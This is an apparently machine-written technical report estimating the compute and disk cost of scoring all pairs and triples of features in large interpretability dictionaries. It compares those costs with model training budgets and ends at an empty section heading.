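# The compute and storage cost of analyzing every pair and triple of features in a large dictionary

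## What is counted, and what the cost is compared with

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behavior from the numbers inside it. A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of a few thousand numbers for every token, called an activation. Single entries in this vector seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers rewrite activations in terms of a much longer list of learned units called features. Many features have a recognizable meaning. For example, one is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on errors in code. The full list is called a feature dictionary, and the largest published dictionaries have tens of millions of features.

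A model's behavior may depend on combinations of features as well as on individual features. A dictionary of 4.5 million features has about 10^13 pairs and 1.5 × 10^19 triples. The compute needed to analyze all of them depends mostly on the type of analysis, since a single pair can take a few thousand arithmetic operations or several trillion. This report compares that compute with the amounts AI developers already use to train the language model and the dictionary. It compares the disk space needed with the space taken up by the activations that dictionary builders save.

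### How a dictionary is made

A dictionary needs more units than the activation has entries because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on synthetic data with five features, which the networks had to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, along directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, but it does little damage because rare features seldom occur together. If large models do the same, their activations hold far more features than their few thousand entries.

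The standard tool for recovering those features is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train separately on activations from the language model. Let x be an activation with d entries and n the number of features. The encoder computes, for every feature i,

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of n directions:

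x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) v_i.

Training adjusts the vectors w_i and v_i and the offsets b_i and c so that x̂ comes close to x while few of the f_i differ from zero. For sparsity, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used a penalty that grows with the feature activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) set all but the k largest values on each token to zero, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used a learned threshold for each feature. In all these designs, a feature's input direction, w_i, determines when it is active, and its output direction, v_i, is what it adds to the reconstruction.

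A transcoder has the same two layers as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reproducing its own input, it predicts the output of a language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) from the MLP's input. Its features therefore stand in for a piece of the model's computation. Each layer of the language model contains an MLP, which processes each token by itself, and an attention step, which moves information between tokens. The practical reason for preferring a transcoder, given in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is that once the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear and a single number describes it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A crosscoder, a related design, reconstructs the activations of several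 layers at once, so one feature can cover a concept that persists from layer to layer.

Developers of proprietary models have built the largest dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features in total across all layers. Other dictionaries of 2025 and 2026 are much smaller. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features. The widest that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models have about a million. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang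 and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the Qwen-Scope dictionaries for Qwen3-8B in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have 65,536. The effort in these releases went into coverage, with separate dictionaries for many layers and often for several places within a layer. The original Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features in total, but they are spread across over 400 dictionaries and many overlap.

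Very few features are active on any one token. The average was below 300 in all three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and on the order of a hundred in the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues. The GPT-4o dictionary allows exactly 64.

Researchers choose the number of features, n, before training the dictionary. A wider dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones, so the same model can yield a million features or thirty million. The number of pairs therefore depends on which dictionary is used. It will probably rise as models grow, because Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

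Even an analysis of every pair of features in a dictionary would miss some of the model's behavior, because the dictionary doesn't capture all of it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16 million features, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, where the original model predicted the token with more than 80% confidence.

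### Why anyone wants a complete account

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing its outputs cannot provide that confidence, because no set of tests covers every input. A complete list of the model's features might, because researchers could use it to make statements of the form "no feature in this model does X". They would also have some chance of noticing dangers that nobody had thought to look for. This hope is called enumerative safety.

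The main objection to the plan is that a list of features leaves out how the features compose. Elhage and colleagues conceded part of this in a footnote. They reasoned that a model that represents the world has to represent unpleasant things in it, so one should expect to find a feature for deceptive behavior, and one learns little from its presence alone. The useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation together. Templeton and colleagues add a similar caution about the features for lying and power-seeking that they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, since a model can represent lies without telling any. A list may also fail to capture general procedures, which probably account for much of what capable models can do. A procedure might appear in a dictionary only as separate features for its intermediate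 results, with nothing to connect them.

Suppose feature C becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and features A and B each add 0.6 to that input. C then needs both A and B to become active. An inventory that describes the three features separately, however accurately, omits this fact. If A stands for a request about chemistry, B for a user who seems to be alone, and C for some behavior that developers want to exclude, a safety argument would have to include it.

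A table of all pairs would go further towards meeting the objection than one might expect. In the setup of Ameisen and colleagues, which holds attention patterns and normalization fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus terms for the prompt's tokens and for reconstruction errors. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times a connection weight. Circuits of any size are then made of pairwise connections and thresholds. In the example, the connections from A to C and from B to C, together with C's threshold, fully determine what happens. But the requirement for both A and B is visible only when the two connections are examined together. The attention patterns also depend on features, and a sum that treats them as fixed does not explain them. Ameisen and colleagues describe their long-term goal as a map of interpretable units whose connections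 hold in every context, but their attribution graphs, which trace the influence of one feature on another, hold for one prompt at a time.

### Counting pairs and triples

A pair is any two different features of one dictionary, and a triple is any three, regardless of order. A dictionary of n features therefore has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. When n is in the millions, these are approximately n²/2 and n³/6, so a dictionary twice as large has about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples.

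| Features in the dictionary | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.0 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| 4.5 million | 1.0 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| 16 million | 1.3 × 10^14 | 6.8 × 10^20 |
| 34 million | 5.8 × 10^14 | 6.6 × 10^21 |

The last row uses a rounded feature count for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The exact count is 33,554,432, which lowers the number of pairs to 5.6 × 10^14. The 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku form 4.5 × 10^14 pairs.

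Some of these features are dead. Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which was true of 65% of the 34 million features, 35% of the 4 million and about 2% of the 1 million. Gao and colleagues changed the training procedure to prevent this, and only 7% of their 16 million features were dead. Leaving out dead features multiplies the number of pairs by the square of the live fraction and the number of triples by its cube. The 34-million-feature Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live features and 7 × 10^13 live pairs, an eighth of the total in the table. The GPT-4 dictionary has fewer features overall but more live ones, about 15 million, which form 1.1 × 10^14 pairs.

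It is less clear whether dropping the dead features is safe. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens would contain fewer than ten mentions of such a person, and possibly none of someone more obscure. A feature that looks dead may just be rare, and anyone who wants to rule out rare dangerous behavior has reason to keep it.

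Order doesn't matter when counting pairs of features that are active together, but it can matter when counting connections, because a connection runs from one feature to another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can directly influence only features in later layers, so each pair has at most one connection. Pairs within a layer have none, which removes about one pair in L if the L layers are equal in size. For a model with dozens of layers, this barely changes the count. If a dictionary's features can connect in both directions, there are about n² connections to score, twice the figure in the table.

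Researchers score pairs and triples in three ways:

- A weight-based score uses only the trained parameters, typically the inner product of one feature's output direction with another's input direction (their virtual weight), and needs no text.
- A co-firing score comes from running the model over a large sample of text and counting how often the features are active on the same token, usually against what chance would produce.
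- An ablation score comes from switching features off, separately and together, and measuring how the model's output or its loss (its prediction error) changes.

The three measures can give different results for the same features. In the invented example, the virtual weights between A and C and between B and C are both positive, but there may be no virtual weight between A and B. A co-firing count would show that C is active only on tokens where A and B both are. On a token where all three are active, ablating A, B or both also switches off C. If A and B affect the output only through C, all three ablations have the same effect on the output. The joint effect is then half the sum of the two separate effects, and that shortfall is the interaction between A and B. This is a causal fact about the model that can't be inferred from the weight between A and B or from the number of times they fire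 together.

### What training costs

This report measures compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOPs per parameter. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOPs per parameter. The 6ND estimate is slightly low because it omits the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

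Google's Gemma 2 2B is a convenient test case because many public dictionaries exist for it. Despite its name, it has 2.6 billion parameters. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 2.6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12, or 3.1 × 10^22 FLOPs. For Gemma 2 9B, with 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, the rule gives 4.3 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Outsiders cannot calculate this precisely for the strongest current models, because the developers keep at least one of the two inputs private. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, do not give the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. A usable stand-in is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Frontier models of 2026 have very likely taken more. A larger training run makes an analysis a smaller fraction of training compute, provided that the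 compute for the analysis does not grow with the model. Scoring from weights nearly meets this condition, because its compute depends on the dictionary and the width of the activation. Ablation does not meet it, because every test runs the model.

The same rule applies to training a dictionary, with the dictionary's parameters in place of the model's. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and its activation at each layer has 2,304 numbers. Each feature needs one input direction and, on average, about 13 output directions, one for every layer it contributes to. That makes 14 × 2,304 parameters per feature, or about 6.5 × 10^10 in all. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, training on a billion tokens takes 3.9 × 10^20 FLOPs, close to their estimate.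 The dictionary is about 25 times as large as the language model, but training it takes only about 1% as much compute because it uses one two-thousandth as much data.

| Training run | FLOPs | H100 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B: 2 million features, 1 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10^20 | 210 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Dictionary for Gemma 2 9B: 5 million features, 3 billion tokens | 6.9 × 10^21 | 3,844 | Ameisen and colleagues |
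| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 17,000 | 6ND |
| All of Gemma Scope | over 6 × 10^22 | over 35,000 | a fifth of GPT-3's training |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 240,000 | 6ND |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 21 million | 6ND |

The hours are for an Nvidia H100 running at about 5 × 10^14 FLOPs a second, half its peak 16-bit speed. The Gemma Scope row is based on Lieberum and colleagues' statement that the project used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule puts its training compute at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, a fifth of which is about 6 × 10^22. On this estimate, Google DeepMind used about twice as much compute on the dictionaries as on training Gemma 2 2B, though the dictionaries also cover the 9B model and parts of a 27B one.

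The compute estimates for cross-layer transcoders could come down, because they assume that the computer multiplies out every feature on every token, although nearly all of the activations are zero. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented code that skips the zeros, but they estimated that it could reduce compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which is 13 for Gemma 2 2B. McDougall and colleagues used such code for Gemma Scope 2 and report that compute then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than to its square as with the simple method.

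The compute needed to train a dictionary also grows faster than the dictionary itself, because more features need more data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge rises roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The compute per token is proportional to n, so total training compute rises as n^1.65. Ten times as many features then take about 45 times as much compute to train, while the number of pairs rises by a factor of 100 and the number of triples by 1,000. If the trend continues and each score takes a fixed amount of compute, each tenfold increase in features multiplies the compute for scoring all pairs, relative to training, by a little over 2. For triples the factor is about 22. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must eventually break, since each feature would otherwise get almost no data to learn from, and training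 large dictionaries would then take even more compute.

Suppose somebody analyzed a dictionary of 4.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B using as much compute as Google used to train the model, 3.1 × 10^22 FLOPs. Divided among the roughly 10^13 pairs of features, that is about 3 billion FLOPs per pair. An inner product of two vectors of 2,304 numbers takes about 4,600 FLOPs, so this is enough for more than half a million inner products per pair. Running the model on a single token takes 5.2 billion FLOPs, so it is not enough for even one token of ablation per pair. Divided among triples, the same compute allows about 2,000 FLOPs each, less than one inner product.

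### What researchers already store

Building dictionaries takes a lot of disk space because researchers usually run the language model once, save its activations and train many dictionaries on the saved copy. Lieberum and colleagues stored every number in 32-bit precision, or 4 bytes. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activation has 3,584 entries, 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer took about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). All layers and sites of the 2B and 9B models together took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project took about 20, or 2.3 × 10^16 bytes. In its announcement of the project's successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind reported storing approximately 110 petabytes (1.1 × 10^17 bytes) of data, presumably mostly activations.

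A table of pairs is large but within the range that one laboratory has already handled. At 2 bytes per score, all pairs of a 4.5-million-feature dictionary fill about 20 terabytes. For 34 million features the table takes 1.2 petabytes, around a twentieth of what Gemma Scope needed. A table of triples exceeds that range even for a dictionary of one million features, where it would fill 330 petabytes, three times the Gemma Scope 2 figure. At 4.5 million features it would fill 30 exabytes, more than 270 times that figure.

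Reading a table of pair scores from disk also takes time. Lieberum and colleagues found that to train a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data, they had to read more than 1 gibibyte a second from disk. At 1 gibibyte a second, reading the pair table for the 34-million-feature dictionary once would take about twelve and a half days. They also calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. Anyone with a table of pair scores faces the same choice between storing and recomputing, and the answer depends on how much computation each score requires.

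## Scoring every pair from the weights alone

Weight-based scores take the least computation of the three, because they do not require running the language model. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that total. Layers rescale the total before using it, but if one treats the rescaling as fixed, each contribution affects a later layer's input independently of the others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to describe direct connections between layers, including layers that are far apart. They multiplied the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one and called the result virtual weights.

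### The virtual weight between two features

The same calculation works for features. Take a feature s from one layer's transcoder and a feature t from the next layer's. When s has activation a_s on a token, it adds a_s v_s to the residual stream, where v_s is its output direction. Feature t takes the inner product of the residual stream with its own input direction, w_t. The part of t's input that comes from s is therefore a_s (v_s · w_t), and the virtual weight is

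V_st = v_s · w_t.

A feature's activation changes from token to token, but its virtual weight to another feature stays the same. If feature A has an activation of 3 on a token and its virtual weight to feature C is 0.2, A adds 0.6 to C's input on that token.

In a cross-layer transcoder, s has a separate output direction for its own layer and for each later one. By the time the residual stream reaches t, it contains everything s has added in between. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sum the output directions first:

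V_st = (Σ v_s^ℓ) · w_t, with the sum running over layers ℓ from s's layer up to the layer before t's.

For a feature in layer 3 and a target in layer 6, the sum covers layers 3, 4 and 5. The summed direction depends on the target's layer, so a program needs a different version of each source feature for each target layer. This adds very little compute if the program handles the target layers in order, because it only has to add one vector to each running sum at each layer. For 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, this takes about 6 × 10^10 additions, while the inner products take about 10^16 FLOPs.

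### Compute and disk space for all pairs

If the rows of a matrix O are the n output directions and the rows of a matrix W are the n input directions, the product O Wᵀ is an n by n table of every virtual weight. Each entry takes d multiplications and about d additions, or 2d FLOPs, so n²/2 pairs take about dn² FLOPs. Computing the entries one at a time would take the same number of FLOPs, but GPUs are much faster at large matrix products because they use each vector many times after loading it once.

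| Dictionary | FLOPs | Time on one H100 | Table at 2 bytes a score | Time to write the table at 1 gibibyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million features, d = 2,304 | 9 × 10^15 | 18 seconds | 4 terabytes | 1 hour |
| 34 million features, d = 8,192 | 10^19 | 5 hours | 1.2 petabytes | 12 days |
| 1 billion features, d = 8,192 | 8 × 10^21 | 4,600 hours | 1 exabyte | 30 years |

These figures are calculations, and nobody has reported scoring every pair in dictionaries this large. The first row is the cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, which takes 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs to train, about 40,000 times as much as scoring its pairs. The second row is the size of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Anthropic has not published the width of that model's activation, so 8,192 is an assumption, and the compute is proportional to it. The third row is about 30 times larger than any published dictionary,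 though some researchers expect to need billions of features. Even at that size, scoring every pair takes about 1/4,600 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Scoring all pairs will take less compute than training the dictionary at any realistic size. An ordinary transcoder has 2dn parameters in its two matrices, so training it on T tokens takes about 12dnT FLOPs. Scoring all pairs takes dn² FLOPs. The ratio of scoring to training is therefore n/(12T), which doesn't depend on the activation width d. For a billion features, scoring would take more compute than training only if the dictionary were trained on fewer than 83 million tokens, and published dictionaries are trained on billions.

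The dictionary in the second row covers a single layer, so its features don't feed into one another. An inner product between two of them only measures how closely the output of one matches what the other responds to. Scoring connections would require a second dictionary at a later layer. Two dictionaries of 34 million features have n² connections between them, which doubles the compute to about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs and the table of scores to 2.3 petabytes. The figures also double for a single dictionary if both directions matter, since v_i · w_j and v_j · w_i usually differ.

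### Why writing takes longer than computing

At the assumed speed, an H100 produces about 1.1 × 10^11 scores a second for the Gemma dictionary, or 217 gigabytes a second at 2 bytes each. The table's last column assumes a writing speed of 1 gibibyte a second, the same as the reading speed used earlier, so writing the scores takes around 200 times as long as computing them. The ratio drops to 57 for an activation of 8,192 numbers, because each score takes more arithmetic but still fills 2 bytes. Writing to many disks at once would be faster, but keeping up with one GPU in the Gemma case would take about 200 disks of this speed.

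The usual solution is tiling, which computes the table one block at a time so that memory never has to hold all of it. For the Gemma dictionary, a convenient block scores one layer's features against another's. With about 77,000 features in each of 26 layers, a block has 5.9 billion scores and takes up 12 gigabytes, which fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPU computes it in about a twentieth of a second. The program then copies out whatever the analysis needs and overwrites the block with the next one. After 325 blocks, it has covered every pair of layers.

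The part worth keeping can be very small. A histogram of all the scores takes a few kilobytes. The ten strongest inputs to each of the 2 million features take about 120 megabytes, at 2 bytes for each score and 4 to identify the other feature. The researcher has to choose what to keep before the run, and a new question may require another run. But a run takes only 18 seconds for the Gemma dictionary and 5 hours for the 34-million-feature one, so repeating it will usually be more practical than storing a petabyte.

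### The dictionary already stores the table

All the scores can also be stored exactly in far less space by keeping the matrices O and W, which together determine every entry in the table O Wᵀ. Every row of the table is a weighted sum of the d rows of Wᵀ. The table's rank, which is the largest number of its rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others, is therefore at most d, however many features there are. Anyone who has the dictionary already has O and W.

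For 4.5 million features and an activation of 4,096 numbers, the two matrices take 74 gigabytes at 2 bytes a number. The table of all ordered pairs would take 40 terabytes, about 550 times as much. For n features and an activation of d numbers, this ratio is n/(2d), so it grows with the dictionary. The ratio is smaller for a cross-layer transcoder, which has many output directions for each feature. The Gemma dictionary takes about 130 gigabytes, a thirtieth of its 4-terabyte table.

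Any score can be recomputed when needed, for 8,192 FLOPs in the 4.5-million-feature case. Computing all of one feature's outgoing connections requires reading 37 gigabytes of input directions, which an H100 that holds them in memory can do in about a hundredth of a second. Reading those scores from a disk, 9 megabytes in total, would take nearly as long at 1 gibibyte a second, so a stored table would save almost no time.

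Elhage and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem in their 2021 work on attention. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single attention head has a table of 2.5 billion entries describing how attending to each token changes the prediction of every token. Because the head passes information through only 64 dimensions, this table can be written as a product of much smaller matrices, and they recommend keeping such tables in that form wherever possible. Some properties of the full table are then easy to compute. For example, its nonzero eigenvalues are those of a 64 by 64 matrix.

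One can also find the average size of a score without computing every score. For the 4.5-million-feature dictionary, the sum of the squared scores for all 20 trillion ordered pairs can be computed from two small matrices, OᵀO and WᵀW. This takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOPs, or 0.6 seconds on an H100, while computing every score takes five and a half minutes.

Shortcuts like this need care because reversing the order of two matrices in a product leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change the sum of the squared entries. Elhage and colleagues' software reordered the matrices for both calculations, so they later had to correct a diagram of how attention heads connect. The corrected diagram showed more connections.

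The two matrices make it easy to look up a specific connection or compute averages over the whole table, but they don't show which few thousand of the 20 trillion scores are largest. Finding those exactly requires computing the whole table in tiles, unless a search method can rule out most pairs in advance.

### What a virtual weight leaves out

A virtual weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token. A feature can also influence a feature in a later layer at a different token, when an attention head copies information between the two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include these routes in their attribution graphs, where the attention pattern is known.

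One could compute a separate table for every attention head. In Gemma 2 2B, each layer has eight heads of 256 dimensions each, so scoring a pair through one head takes about 512 FLOPs. Two features in different layers are nine layers apart on average, with 72 heads between them. Scoring every pair through all the heads between its two features would take about 7 × 10^16 FLOPs, or two and a half minutes on an H100. Storing the results would take nearly 300 terabytes, because each pair has 72 more scores.

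Ameisen and colleagues saw two problems with tables like these. A score through a head is useful only to someone who knows when the head attends from one token to the other. Information can also pass through several heads in succession, which tables for single heads do not cover.

Virtual weights also leave out the threshold that t's total input has to pass, which is the nonlinear part of the computation. They don't show whether s and t are ever active together either, and Ameisen and colleagues found that features that never are can still have large virtual weights. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game, many had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference between features that share too few dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such interference a central issue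 for describing a model's circuits across all inputs.

### Weight-based accounts of features so far

Researchers have had more success with small, related groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues gave their models all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, and examined the virtual weights among the features active on them. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs. Most connections among these features made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed into features for answers ending in 5. But selecting features this way requires activations, so the method does not use weights alone.

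In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to describe individual features mainly from weights. Their method, WeightLens, compares a transcoder feature's input direction with the output directions of all features in earlier layers. It keeps the connections more than three standard deviations from the average and collects the tokens that describe those earlier features. It then runs the language model on each token and drops those that don't activate the feature. For 26 transcoders of 16,384 features each, the size commonly used for Gemma 2 2B, the comparisons require 8.7 × 10^10 inner products, which an H100 can compute in less than a second.

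The method produced a confirmed description for 33% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 59% in GPT-2 Small and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. In tests on about 250 features per layer, these descriptions were roughly as good as ones based on the texts that most activate each feature. Many of the remaining features depend on context, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone do not capture those well.

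The final check with the language model would become more important in a larger dictionary. If the virtual weights into a feature followed a normal distribution, about 22 out of 16,384 would exceed the average by at least three standard deviations by chance, compared with about 2,700 out of 2 million. A fixed cutoff therefore lets through more irrelevant connections as the dictionary grows, while a stricter one could exclude weak connections that matter.

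Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, scored all pairs of features for their effect on attention, which ordinary virtual weights omit. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and gives more attention to those that match. Liu and Deng passed the output direction of every feature through the query and key weights of each head in the next layer. The score for features i and j in a head is

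s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head,

where q_i is the query that feature i produces, k_j is the key that feature j produces, and d_head is the number of dimensions the head works in. A high score means that a token where i is active tends to attend to a token where j is active.

Liu and Deng did this for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B and 32,768 for Llama. Llama has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so the full set is about 10^12 scores, half as many as for the 2-million-feature dictionary above. The inner products take about half a second on an H100, but the scores would fill 2 terabytes. They summarized each feature by its ten highest scores in each head, choosing ten partly to keep the computational budget manageable.

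Many features turned out to be selective. Liu and Deng simulated a competition in which each feature divides its attention among all the features in the dictionary. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features gave over 95% of their attention to ten others in at least one head, compared with 10% in Llama. They then removed selective features one at a time on prompts that strongly activate them, and compared the effect with that of removing a similar but unselective feature. Removing the selective feature changed the head's attention more in at least 93% of cases in every layer they tested. This is good evidence that the scores identify features that matter to a head, but weaker evidence about particular pairs, because the experiment removed single features and did not check whether attention shifted away from the ten predicted partners.

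Liu and Deng give two reasons why Llama's lower figure may be partly due to its larger dictionary, and both would apply more strongly to a dictionary of millions of features. First, each feature in their simulation competes with every other feature in the dictionary, whereas at most a few hundred are active on a real token. Second, larger dictionaries split features. If two new features share the output of an old one equally, each has half the original score with any third feature, so a connection that was above the cutoff may fall below it.

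Another way to judge virtual weights is to remove them and measure how the model's loss changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for ranking parts of a model by importance and applies it to the small model of Olah and colleagues, which has a table of 128 by 128 virtual weights. The test keeps the highest-ranked weights, sets the rest to zero and measures the loss, then repeats this for many different numbers of weights kept. Removing many weights at once can reveal interactions that removing them one at a time would miss. With the new method's ranking, the model had a lower loss at some settings than it had with all its weights, so some of the removed weights had been harmful. The table has 16,384 entries, and the 2-million-feature dictionary has about a hundred million times as many pairs.

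## Counting which features fire together in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Virtual weights don't show whether two features are ever active on the same token. To find out, a researcher has to run the model on text and count. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form 4.5 × 10^14 pairs. An average of 235 features are active on a token, and training used about 16 billion tokens. Nobody has reported counting co-firing for all of these pairs, so the costs below are calculations for a sample of one billion tokens.

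### Two ways to count

One way to count the pairs of features that fire together is to build a matrix A with a row for each token and a column for each feature. An entry is 1 if the feature is active on the token and 0 if not. The product AᵀA gives the number of tokens on which each pair fires together. Each pair takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so all pairs take 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, about twice the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding zeros, because more than 99.999% of the entries in A are zeros.

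The other way is to go through the text token by token, list the active features and add 1 to a counter for every pair on the list. A token with 235 active features has 235 × 234/2 = 27,495 pairs, so a billion such tokens take 2.7 × 10^13 increments. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the number of active features varies and the number of pairs grows with its square. If half the tokens had 135 active features and half had 335, the average would still be 235, but the count would take 18% more increments.

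An increment is much slower than a FLOP because it changes a number at an unpredictable place in memory. Even at only a billion increments a second, listing pairs takes about 8 hours, while the dense product takes 500,000 hours on an H100.

| Step, for 1 billion tokens | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running the language model | 2 × 10^19 FLOPs | 11 H100 hours |
| Running the encoder | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs | 137 H100 hours |
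| Counting with the dense product | 9 × 10^23 FLOPs | 500,000 H100 hours |
| Counting by listing active pairs | 2.7 × 10^13 increments | 8 hours at a billion a second |

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the first two rows assume 10 billion parameters and an activation of 4,096 numbers. On these assumptions, computing the feature activations takes far longer than counting the pairs. Most of that time goes to the encoder, which computes 30 million inner products per token to find the 235 active features. The language model would need more than 120 billion parameters to use as much compute as the encoder.

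Getting activations for a billion tokens takes well under 1% of the compute used to train the dictionary, because training runs the encoder forwards and backwards on 16 times as much text and also has to fit a decoder several times larger than the encoder. The activations only have to be computed once, since a researcher can save them and recount with different definitions or for a different subset of features. At 4 bytes to identify each active feature and 2 for its activation, the whole sample takes up 1.4 terabytes.

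For small dictionaries, the dense product is the better choice because GPUs compute it so quickly. With 235 active features and a billion increments a second, the two methods take equal time at about 117,000 features. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small, with only 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, or about 6.6 billion pairs. A dense count of those pairs over their 10 million tokens would take an H100 under five minutes. They could not save the 3 trillion activations, most of them zeros, so they processed about 4,000 tokens at a time and kept only running totals for each pair.

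Both methods require a rule for when a feature counts as active. Balcells and colleagues required at least 20% of the feature's maximum activation, because using the same cutoff for every feature would suit some but mean that others never counted as active. Some dictionaries keep only the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature is active on a token can depend on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by first using 5 million tokens to set a fixed threshold for each feature, chosen so that the feature fires about as often as it did under the batch rule.

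### Storing the counts

The 2.7 × 10^13 increments can reach at most 2.7 × 10^13 different pairs, or 6% of the total, so at least 94% of pairs have a count of zero. A table that stores only the nonzero counts needs 12 bytes per pair, 4 for each feature and 4 for the count, so it takes up at most 330 terabytes. If the program sorts the table by the first feature, it needs to write each first feature only once, which lowers the limit to 220 terabytes. The actual size will be smaller because many increments go to pairs that already have a count. A full table with 4-byte counts would take 1.8 petabytes.

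Keeping only pairs that fire together at least m times shrinks the table further, because at most 2.7 × 10^13/m pairs can reach that count. The table then takes up at most 33 terabytes with a minimum of 10, or 3.3 terabytes with a minimum of 100. This shrinks only the finished table, since the program has to finish counting a pair before it can discard it. The program can limit memory use by handling one block of features at a time, but it then has to read the 1.4-terabyte file again for every block.

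For two features of average frequency, a count of 10 is strong evidence that they are related, because it is about 160 times what chance would produce. But two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 10,000 will also fire together about 10 times in a billion tokens. A cutoff on the raw count therefore keeps many uninformative pairs of common features and drops rare pairs that may be informative. Dividing each count by the number expected from chance corrects for how common the features are, but it does not recover the rare pairs that the cutoff dropped.

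### How much text it takes to see a pair

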